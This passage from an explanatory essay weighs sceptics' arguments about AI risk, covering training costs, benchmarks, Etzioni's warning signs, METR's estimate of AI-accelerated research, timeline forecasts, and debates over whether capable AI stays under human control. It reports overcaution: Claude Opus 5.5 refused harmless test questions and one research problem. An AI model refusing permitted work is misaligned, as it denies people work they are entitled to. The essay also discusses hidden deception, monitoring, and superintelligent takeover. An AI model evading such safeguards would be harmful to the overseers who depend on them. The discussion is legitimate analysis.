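This takes so much labour because reinforcement learning needs a way to score a model's work. AlphaGo's reward was easy to define because a game of Go ends with a winner, but the quality of a contract or a financial forecast is much harder to score. Somebody has to build a training environment for the model to practise in. It has three main parts: a simulated workplace (such as a web browser or a set of company files), a task to do there, and a way of marking the result.

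In September 2025, TechCrunch gave the example of an agent that has to buy a pair of socks in a simulated online shop. Even this simple task takes careful design, because the environment must return a sensible score if the agent gets lost in a menu or buys too many socks.

The same TechCrunch article cited a report by The Information that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its AI to build financial models. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, said that month that it was paying them over $1.5 million a day. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI published interviews with people in the business, one of whom said a single training task usually cost between $200 and $2,000;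 at $1,000 each, $1 billion would buy a million tasks.

Testing needs experts too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. The researchers worked with 14 specialist data companies to produce the tasks.

A sceptic can fairly say that a score like 41.3 per cent partly reflects what many bankers, lawyers and designers taught the model. This is specialist effort as Etzioni describes it, since the experts frame problems, prepare data and define success.

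Even so, the economics of specialist work have changed. The years of work on AlphaGo produced a system that could only play Go, whereas a training environment for spreadsheets improves a model that can also write software and read contracts. Users may then combine those skills in ways that no environment covered. The developer also pays for the training once, however many millions of people use the result, while every new human accountant has to be trained from the beginning.

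In December 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that people learn software at work, from a few mistakes and a colleague's advice, without practising every program before they start. If models were about to learn this way, he argued, it would be pointless to spend so much on teaching them spreadsheets and web browsers in advance, and if they are not, human-level AI is not close. He added that much of any job consists of small skills specific to one workplace, such as recognising a certain kind of cell in one laboratory's slides, and that no developer will ever build a training environment for each of them.

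Patel is right that a fully general learner would not need all this preparation. The spending is weaker evidence about when such a learner will arrive, because a company that expected models to learn on the job in two years would still want to sell a better product this year. The need for preparation also matters less for safety than for the definition of general AI, because a model that learned to break into computers through ten thousand purchased exercises is no less dangerous than one that learned unaided.

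Outsiders would most like to know how well models do work that nobody prepared them for. This is hard to find out because developers rarely publish what they trained on. Epoch AI came fairly close to measuring this by testing models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

When one of Epoch's researchers tried something similar in February, AI failed every task. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models averaged 65 per cent on the marking scheme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Much of the skill evidently carries over to an unfamiliar workplace, but not yet enough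 for Epoch to leave the work to AI.

### Uneven reliability and physical work

A specialised program that works on a thousand cases will usually work on the next one, but general models are harder to predict, which creates a different kind of work for their users.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, and those within a family differ in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

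Kelly and colleagues wanted to know how often a model would be right every time. For a single question with *c* correct answers out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Six correct answers give 1. Five give 5/15, so a single slip cuts the score for that question to a third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the family, which is the chance of getting 16 answers right out of 16.

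The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try but averaged about 86 per cent on this stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91 per cent on a single try to 63 per cent on the stricter measure, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, often by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its strict score rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision questions. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the pictures and least accurate on the mathematics.

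The models are less error-prone than these figures suggest. The question-writers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, and they threw out any family of questions if more than a quarter of people got the first one wrong. Individual people got 90.8 per cent of the remaining first questions right, below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody asked the same person the same question six times, so there is no human score to compare with the strict one. The models' scores are also rising quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 50 on the strict measure, and its successor scored about 74.

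Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, had early access to that successor. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called it "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they do with a computer. In his experience, its unevenness no longer showed up as simple errors, which made it harder to describe. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that some simple errors remain, mainly in vision. In both accounts, success at one task doesn't reliably predict success at the next, so users who can't predict the failures have to check for them.

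Mollick's definition and the Remote Labor Index both leave out physical work, where progress has been slower. Etzioni would recognise the reason, which is a lack of ready-made training data. Language models could start from a vast stock of text that people had written for other purposes, but no such stock exists for the movements of a robot's hands. The company Physical Intelligence trained its first general robot model in 2024 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, which is less time than a child spends awake before turning three. Much of that data was recorded while people steered the machines.

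In a September 2025 essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that companies hoping to teach robots dexterity from video were leaving out touch, which human hands depend on. This may be changing too, as Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 made substantial progress on robotics tests and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. For now, the sceptics' description of AI still fits plumbing much better than programming.

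### The five parts of specialist effort today

Etzioni thought framing the problem was the part of the work that machines could not begin to do. People still choose almost all the problems. They write the freelance briefs, and Sumner picked the Riemann hypothesis. But in many cases they no longer have to break the problem down. OpenAI's team divided each olympiad problem into parts for o1-ioi, while o3 worked on the whole problem. A large part of the achievement with AlphaGo was deciding that Go could be reduced to judging moves and judging positions. A model asked for a proof or a program now makes decisions of that kind itself.

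Users now do almost no work to prepare data, while developers need people to do more of it than before. A user supplies an instruction and perhaps some files. The developer pays experts by the hour to write examples and exercises, though models write some of these too. The 2026 pipeline for programming contests, for example, relied partly on synthetic data, meaning data that a program generates.

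The work of designing a method has changed the most. One model and one way of training it can now handle tasks that would once have needed dozens of separate designs, so a person with a new task usually doesn't need to design a method. Improving the general method is still highly specialised work, which researchers increasingly share with AI.

Setting the goal takes less human work when a machine can check the result. Machines can do this for games, programs that come with tests and proofs written in Lean, which are the areas where AI has advanced furthest with the least help. They can also mark short answers. A Gemini model graded all the responses in *Humanity's First Exam*, and when another company's model reviewed the answers Gemini had marked wrong, only about 3 per cent looked defensible. For other tasks, people still write the marking schemes or do the marking. Mazeika and colleagues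 had people grade every freelance project because no automatic system could judge such work in 2025.

People also still do most of the testing and fitting. The proof checker Lean could check the 3-SAT algorithm. For the result about the Riemann hypothesis, copies of Claude searched for counterexamples and proved the finding again from scratch. Claude then recommended that a human number theorist look at it, and Anthropic had two of its own mathematicians do so. Ordinary work rarely has a proof checker, and small error rates add up. If a model gets each step of a 20-step job right 98 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, it finishes the whole job correctly only about two times in three.

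## Whether the sceptics' own warning signs have appeared, and how much time they leave

In his 2020 article, Oren Etzioni named four advances that would warn people that superintelligence was close: AI that frames its own learning problems, self-driving cars, AI doctors and machines that can hold a real conversation. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air. According to *Response to Oren Etzioni*, he thought Andrew Ng's remark about Mars would be "entirely correct" until these advances began to appear.

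Few sceptics have committed themselves so plainly. But Etzioni set no pass marks, so each score depends on how strictly one reads him.

### AI that frames its own learning problems

Etzioni called this sign "the automatic formulation of learning problems". He gave the example of a teenager learning to drive, who decides what to practise, and he thought machines could not do anything like this.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured something close to it, which is how well a model chooses experiments. They wrote eight new problems in AI research, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words, reads the results and decides what to try next, but it cannot write or run the code. An AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, does the programming for every participant, human or machine, so that differences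 in coding skill don't affect the score. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100, a processor made for AI work.

Twenty-four experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, attempted the problems under the same limits and without AI advice. At least two tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the model needed. For example, a model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 scores 2.

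Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight problems, so its score comes from seven. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, doubling took 14 months. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The recent jump in scores therefore comes mostly from models reaching good results sooner.

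Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, which was the part Etzioni cared about most. They also supplied a clean way to measure progress, which real research often lacks. When they withheld it on four problems, the score of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop. In almost every one of these runs, the model built its own test to measure progress, a modest example of the problem-framing that Etzioni had said machines could not do.

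None of the 540 model submissions the team classified contained a truly new component, as a sceptic might also point out. None of the human experts' submissions contained one either. Of the human submissions, 72 per cent combined known methods, 20 per cent tuned a known recipe and 8 per cent modified an existing component. Forty hours on one processor may be too little to invent a new component.

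Models do worse at deciding which problems deserve attention. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had Claude write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to rate them. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers had a clear preference. The team estimates that human researchers would agree with the test's answers about 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, which is barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, given a margin of error of about ten points on 92 pairs. The answers are human opinions, which may be wrong, and Anthropic has released newer models since the test appeared in August.

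The best evidence from inside a laboratory comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, reviewing internal test scores, computing records and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

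The estimate is less firm than "twice as fast" suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the main point.

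The evidence most relevant to Etzioni's sign is METR's finding, reported in Bot Mutiny, that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

This warning sign has partly appeared. Models now plan experiments, build tests and revise their approach, usually after a person has given them the problem. Etzioni's learner driver also had her own reason for wanting to drive. If the sign includes having such a reason, current models are not close to meeting it, though a machine can be dangerous even when someone else chose the problem it is working on.

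### Self-driving cars

Etzioni noted that self-driving cars were arriving later than promoters such as Elon Musk had predicted, because AI could fail catastrophically in unusual situations, for example when a person in a wheelchair crosses the street. He would count this warning sign as having appeared "only when human-level driving is achieved".

Waymo, Google's sister company, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Its cars had driven 127 million miles this way by September 2025. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the first 56.7 million of those miles with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian.

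Those researchers work for Waymo, though federal rules require the company to report its crashes. Deaths are still too rare for a comparison, because American drivers have about 1.3 fatalities per 100 million miles, or only one or two in 127 million miles.

Self-driving cars still have trouble in unusual situations. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked the streets. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation, and too many arrived at once. That month Waymo also recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

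This warning sign had appeared by 2025 if human-level driving means crashing no more often than people do on the same streets, but it has still not appeared if the term means driving wherever a competent adult can, including on an unmapped mountain road in snow. Etzioni's emphasis on unusual situations favours the stricter reading.

*New article from Oren Etzioni* adds that anyone who puts self-driving cars and AI doctors into everyday use must first solve some limited safety problems. This is a real benefit of gradual progress, but the solutions may not work for a general AI. Waymo's give little reason to expect that they would, since they rely on familiar cities and on people who can help when the software can't resolve a situation.

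### AI doctors

By 2020, AI could already read some medical images better than specialists, but Etzioni did not count that as an AI doctor. An AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues, approximating a human doctor's abilities "across a wide range of tasks and unanticipated circumstances". Exam scores are therefore weak evidence of whether this sign has appeared, because whoever writes an exam question has already selected the relevant facts.

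Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested the medical interview in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*. Actors playing patients in 159 cases held text conversations with AMIE, a Google system, and with 20 primary-care doctors. Specialists who read the conversations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and its diagnoses were more accurate. The text format favoured AMIE, because doctors rarely meet new patients by text and can usually examine them.

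Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied real patients over 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. Some clinicians had an OpenAI model that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. They made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries. The system was useful, but the clinicians still talked to the patients, examined them and made the decisions.

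Results can be much worse when no clinician is involved. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used whatever source they liked, such as a search engine. Participants using the models left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the replies. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

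This warning sign has not appeared either. AI can do several parts of a doctor's job very well, but none of these studies put a system in charge of a broad range of patients and followed what happened to them. A trial that did so and found outcomes as good as those of ordinary general practice would show that the sign had appeared. Laws and liability might delay such a trial for years, so the lack of one is not very strong evidence that the technology is incapable.

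### Substantive conversation

Etzioni's last sign was "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic". He had told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on bag because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa didn't know. The sentence about the trophy is a Winograd schema, a puzzle in which only common sense reveals what a word such as "it" refers to. Etzioni thought a machine that couldn't work this out was far from being able to take over the world.

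This warning sign has appeared. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular kind of young person, and 36 per cent of the time without those instructions. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

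Five minutes of mostly casual chat hardly covers a rich topic, so the experiment supports the score less well than ordinary use, in which people now discuss contracts, symptoms and proofs with chatbots at length. Etzioni said that GPT-3 did not really understand what it discussed, and the same objection could be made to current chatbots, but his sign concerned what a machine could do in a conversation.

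He had left the full Turing test off his list because he thought that passing it would mean human-level AI had already arrived. The 2025 result casts doubt on that view, because in the same year the best AI agent completed only 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard.

### The three things Dubhashi and Lappin found missing

In 2017 Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin listed learning without labels, complex reasoning and a loop of self-improvement as things AI lacked. Learning without labels came first. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which nobody had to label because the answers were already in it. Developers have since gone back to paying people for examples and training environments, but they use these to refine a model that has already learned a great deal from unlabelled data.

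Complex reasoning has also appeared, at least in mathematics and programming, where gold-medal olympiad scores and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis leave little doubt. It is less consistent elsewhere, and extra reasoning still does little to help a model that has miscounted the mugs in a picture.

Self-improvement is the hardest warning sign to judge. If METR is right, models are helping to build better models, which will presumably help to build the next ones. People still run the process, however, whereas Dubhashi and Lappin wrote about an algorithm that improves itself. It also matters whether the gains from each round shrink. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), who finds the report alarming, regrets in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed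 the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. A loop run by people has started, but nobody outside the company can check how fast it is likely to proceed.

### How to choose a better warning sign

The scores show a weakness in the list. A useful warning sign should rarely give a false alarm or appear too late, and the self-driving car could do both. An engineering team can produce a very good self-driving car that can do nothing else, so this sign could appear while general AI remained distant. It could also appear too late, because a system might match the best human researchers and still, like today's chatbots, be unable to drive.

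Tests of conversation have a related problem. A reader's comment in *Response to Oren Etzioni* notes that GPT-2 had raised the best machine score on Winograd schemas from 63 to 71 per cent, against about 92 per cent for people. The reader would not be very impressed by a human-level score, because the puzzles have a rigid format. A developer can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles and get a high score with little gain in common sense. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less informative once people aim at it.

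Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic way to choose warning signs. Experts start from the outcome of concern and identify milestones that would come before it. They then draw a diagram together, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever reaching the first would help to reach the second. Good canaries, or warning signs, are the milestones with unusually many arrows leading out, because reaching one makes progress likely towards several others.

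In such a diagram, human-level driving, one of Etzioni's four signs, would have few outgoing arrows, perhaps to delivery robots and other vehicles. Another sign, AI that can frame and investigate its own research problems, would have arrows to nearly everything, including better cars and better doctors. It is therefore the most informative of the four, and the partial evidence for it deserves more weight than complete success in driving.

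Cremer and Whittlestone applied the method to two examples, AI applications that could undermine democracy and progress towards high-level machine intelligence. The book version of *Artificial Canaries* describes the method as a prototype. Its obvious weakness is that the arrows are experts' opinions about technologies that don't exist yet. Experts in 2017 might well have drawn an arrow from understanding language to passing the Turing test, and none in the other direction. They would have been less likely to guess that predicting the next word would lead to olympiad mathematics. The diagram at least records the guesses, so people can correct them as AI reaches the milestones.

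### Whether the signs leave ample time

Etzioni wrote that "if and when a canary 'collapses'", there would be "ample time" for safety work. He required only one canary to collapse, so by his own rule the collapse of the conversation canary is enough to make preparation timely, and Ng's remark about Mars no longer applies.

Etzioni gave no argument for his claim about how much time the warning signs would leave, and his critic had a point in objecting that a sign that general AI is near cannot leave much. Etzioni also thought AI was decades away from the versatility of a five-year-old, yet one of his warning signs appeared within about five years.

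Forecasts of how much time remains differ enormously. The AI Futures Project, which published a scenario called AI 2027, revised its dates in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a superhuman AI researcher as an AI that a company would choose, working without human researchers, over the world's best human team working without AI. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, about a different milestone. It published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

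| Forecasters | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 |

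The AI Futures dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development substantially, and the panel's on the milestone arriving this century. The gap is partly because the two groups are forecasting different things. AI might take over AI research in 2027 and still need decades to match good lawyers, teachers and managers at everything they do. But the forecasters also disagree, partly about whether automated research would quickly produce everything else. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 somewhere near even, and that is in most respects harder than beating the 90th percentile.

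Neither forecast deserves much deference. The AI Futures Project revised its dates in November, only months after Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that they had hardly moved. The largest single reason for the revision was METR's report. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Lifland and colleagues use that figure, though even their most aggressive August forecast had given it a chance of less than 4 per cent. The new dates therefore depend heavily on an estimate that has a wide range and is based on mostly secret evidence.

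The group has also overestimated the pace of progress before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent.

The panel has the opposite problem, because it answered months before METR's report appeared and its members belong to groups that have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Eighteen months is a short period, though, and a forecaster who underestimated progress by 2026 may still be right about 2050.

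Extending a recent trend doesn't settle how much time is left either. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's earlier model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. The confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, which implies a yearly improvement of anywhere from fivefold to more than a hundredfold.

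Etzioni also assumed that people would notice when a canary died. Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months later. If specialists with internal data can disagree for that long about whether a sign has appeared, some of the lead time will be gone before anyone uses it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow, so the signs may become harder to read.

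Waiting for a warning sign before starting safety work fails if the work takes longer than the time left after the sign appears. If the Turing test result of March 2025 counts as the sign, that time is less than three years on the AI Futures Project's dates and about 25 years on the panel's. A ten-year safety programme that began with the sign would finish far too late on the first forecast and well in time on the second. Etzioni's "ample time" therefore depends on the slower forecast being right, which people who began the work before 2020 did not have to assume.

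## The second argument for dismissal: capable AI would stay under human control

One model can now write software and read contracts, so few people can dismiss the danger on the ground that every AI system does a single task, and many sceptics no longer try. They accept that AI is becoming more capable, and some accept that it may eventually outdo people at most mental work, but they expect people to stay in control of it. Some trust the way companies and governments adopt new technology. Others doubt that a machine would ever want power, or ask how it could kill everyone even if it did.

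### Slow adoption and ordinary safeguards

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, made the most detailed case for this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that it will change society over decades, and that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. Their view doesn't depend on AI falling short of expectations. Interest in the essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some people in 2025, and they wrote in their newsletter of the same name that anyone persuaded by the disappointment had possibly misunderstood the thesis.

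Their argument begins with the gap between inventing a method and using it. Somebody has to turn the method into a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor had catalogued about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, largely because complicated models are hard to check. The company Epic, for example, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of the cases it predicted in the tests were ones doctors already knew about.

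Electricity was also slow to raise productivity. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and a clear rise, because factory owners had to redesign their factories before electric motors were much use to them.

The second part of the argument separates capability from power. People who fear a takeover usually assume that a capable enough machine will acquire power, so they focus on making sure it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor focus instead on keeping it from acquiring power. They point out that people today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but far more control over the world, thanks to their tools, which now include AI. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, a summary of their 2024 book, concludes that a rogue machine would face people who have AI of their own and would have no obvious advantage over them.

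Most of the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor recommend come from other branches of engineering. Companies can audit a system before release and monitor it afterwards. They can add circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set limit, and make its actions reversible. The principle of least privilege, from computer security, gives each program only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would end up approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

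They expect the market to help. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently, because a social harm is much harder to trace to a recommendation program than an injury is to a car.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to Bostrom's paperclip machine. Suppose a company tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and the robot steals the paperclips or breaks traffic laws. The company would switch it off and redesign it. A system that takes instructions too literally would therefore fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it a large one. A system might hide its faults until it had power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems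 to look for signs of deceit.

### Where the boldest adopters set the pace

The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest buyers determine how fast a technology spreads, and that hospitals and courts show only how the most careful ones behave. Two days before the group began writing, an untested update had led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler". Its owners took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The group also cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything.

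The most important adopters in the group's scenario are AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the armed forces. AI companies are expert users with few rules to slow them down, and METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic suggests that the group was right about them. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, which excludes one of the areas where a rival's progress most tempts people to skip precautions.

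Both sides can be right about how fast AI is adopted. Waymo needed more than a decade to launch its first driverless taxi service, while programmers took up AI within a few years. They disagree about whether fast adoption inside a few companies is dangerous by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks come much more from deploying AI than from developing it, so what happens in a laboratory matters little until a product is released.

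The two sides also disagree about how long ordinary safeguards would last. AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and restricted access are useful while AI is near human level, and that they might work indefinitely if it stayed there. It compares a far more capable system to a foreign intelligence agency. A good password protects most people from most criminals, but a government defending itself against spies also has to ask whether its own staff are loyal. Similarly, people who depend on a very capable AI would need to know what it is trying to do as well as what it can access.

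A great deal therefore depends on whether AI will become much more capable than the people using it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that in many fields people already perform close to the best that is possible, because the rest is chance. They gave two examples, forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests, and predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at either. The AI Futures Project saw no reason why the limit should lie exactly at the current human level, and noted that human forecasting had improved a good deal since the 1980s.

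The persuasion half of the prediction now looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI beat debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests involving charity, since people often give willingly, so the result does not strictly refute them. But it is hard to believe that professional canvassers were close to the limit of persuasion when AI raised so much more.

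Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from a machine with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast such risks with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove the uncertainty.

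The AI Futures Project doubts that the two kinds of risk are different, and thinks it would be a mistake to set the speculative kind aside anyway. In early March 2020, some people thought a global pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it depended on several things nobody had yet proved. The asteroid example supports the same reply, because astronomers who did not know whether the true risk was zero began measuring at once. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a priority, so the two sides are closer in practice than their titles suggest.

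### Machines with no wish to dominate

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook for years, is unworried for a different reason. In a 2019 article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Our ancestors lived in groups where clever individuals could rise in rank and leave more children. AI has no such history, so a machine could be extremely intelligent without wanting to dominate.

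In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) also argue from biology that intelligence does not determine whether one species wipes out another. They reject the common claim that a more intelligent species naturally wipes out a less intelligent one, and say that species living together very often come to depend on each other. Hundreds of millions of years ago, in the Late Devonian, spreading plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants.

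LeCun is right that intelligence does not imply ambition, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on ambition. A machine would pursue his instrumental goals only because they help with its task. The Devonian plants also had no wish to dominate anything, yet they caused a mass extinction as a side effect of growing.

LeCun could answer that designers can build limits into a machine's objective, and that a machine with a modest task and a penalty for overreaching has little reason to seek power. This is a good answer if the designers get the limits right and the machine learns the objective they intended. But safety then depends on the quality of the engineering, because the absence of an inborn drive no longer guarantees it.

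### How a machine could kill everyone

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had called AlphaGo's skills narrow, asks about the last step. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety team at Anthropic, publicly supported him and said the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Coxon then told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years.

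Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that even if machines were superintelligent, were trying to take over and could not be unplugged, somebody would still have to explain how that motive and intelligence would lead to the death of every human. He expects superintelligence eventually, but does not believe that machines are trying to take over or soon will be. He says that he has never seen the people who predict extinction deal with the question in a sophisticated way. In his view they underrate human beings and know nothing about how wars work.

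Marcus considers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) the best attempt, but finds its account of the extinction itself weak. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists the book's three stated premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost certainly want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. Marcus's question is about the first premise.

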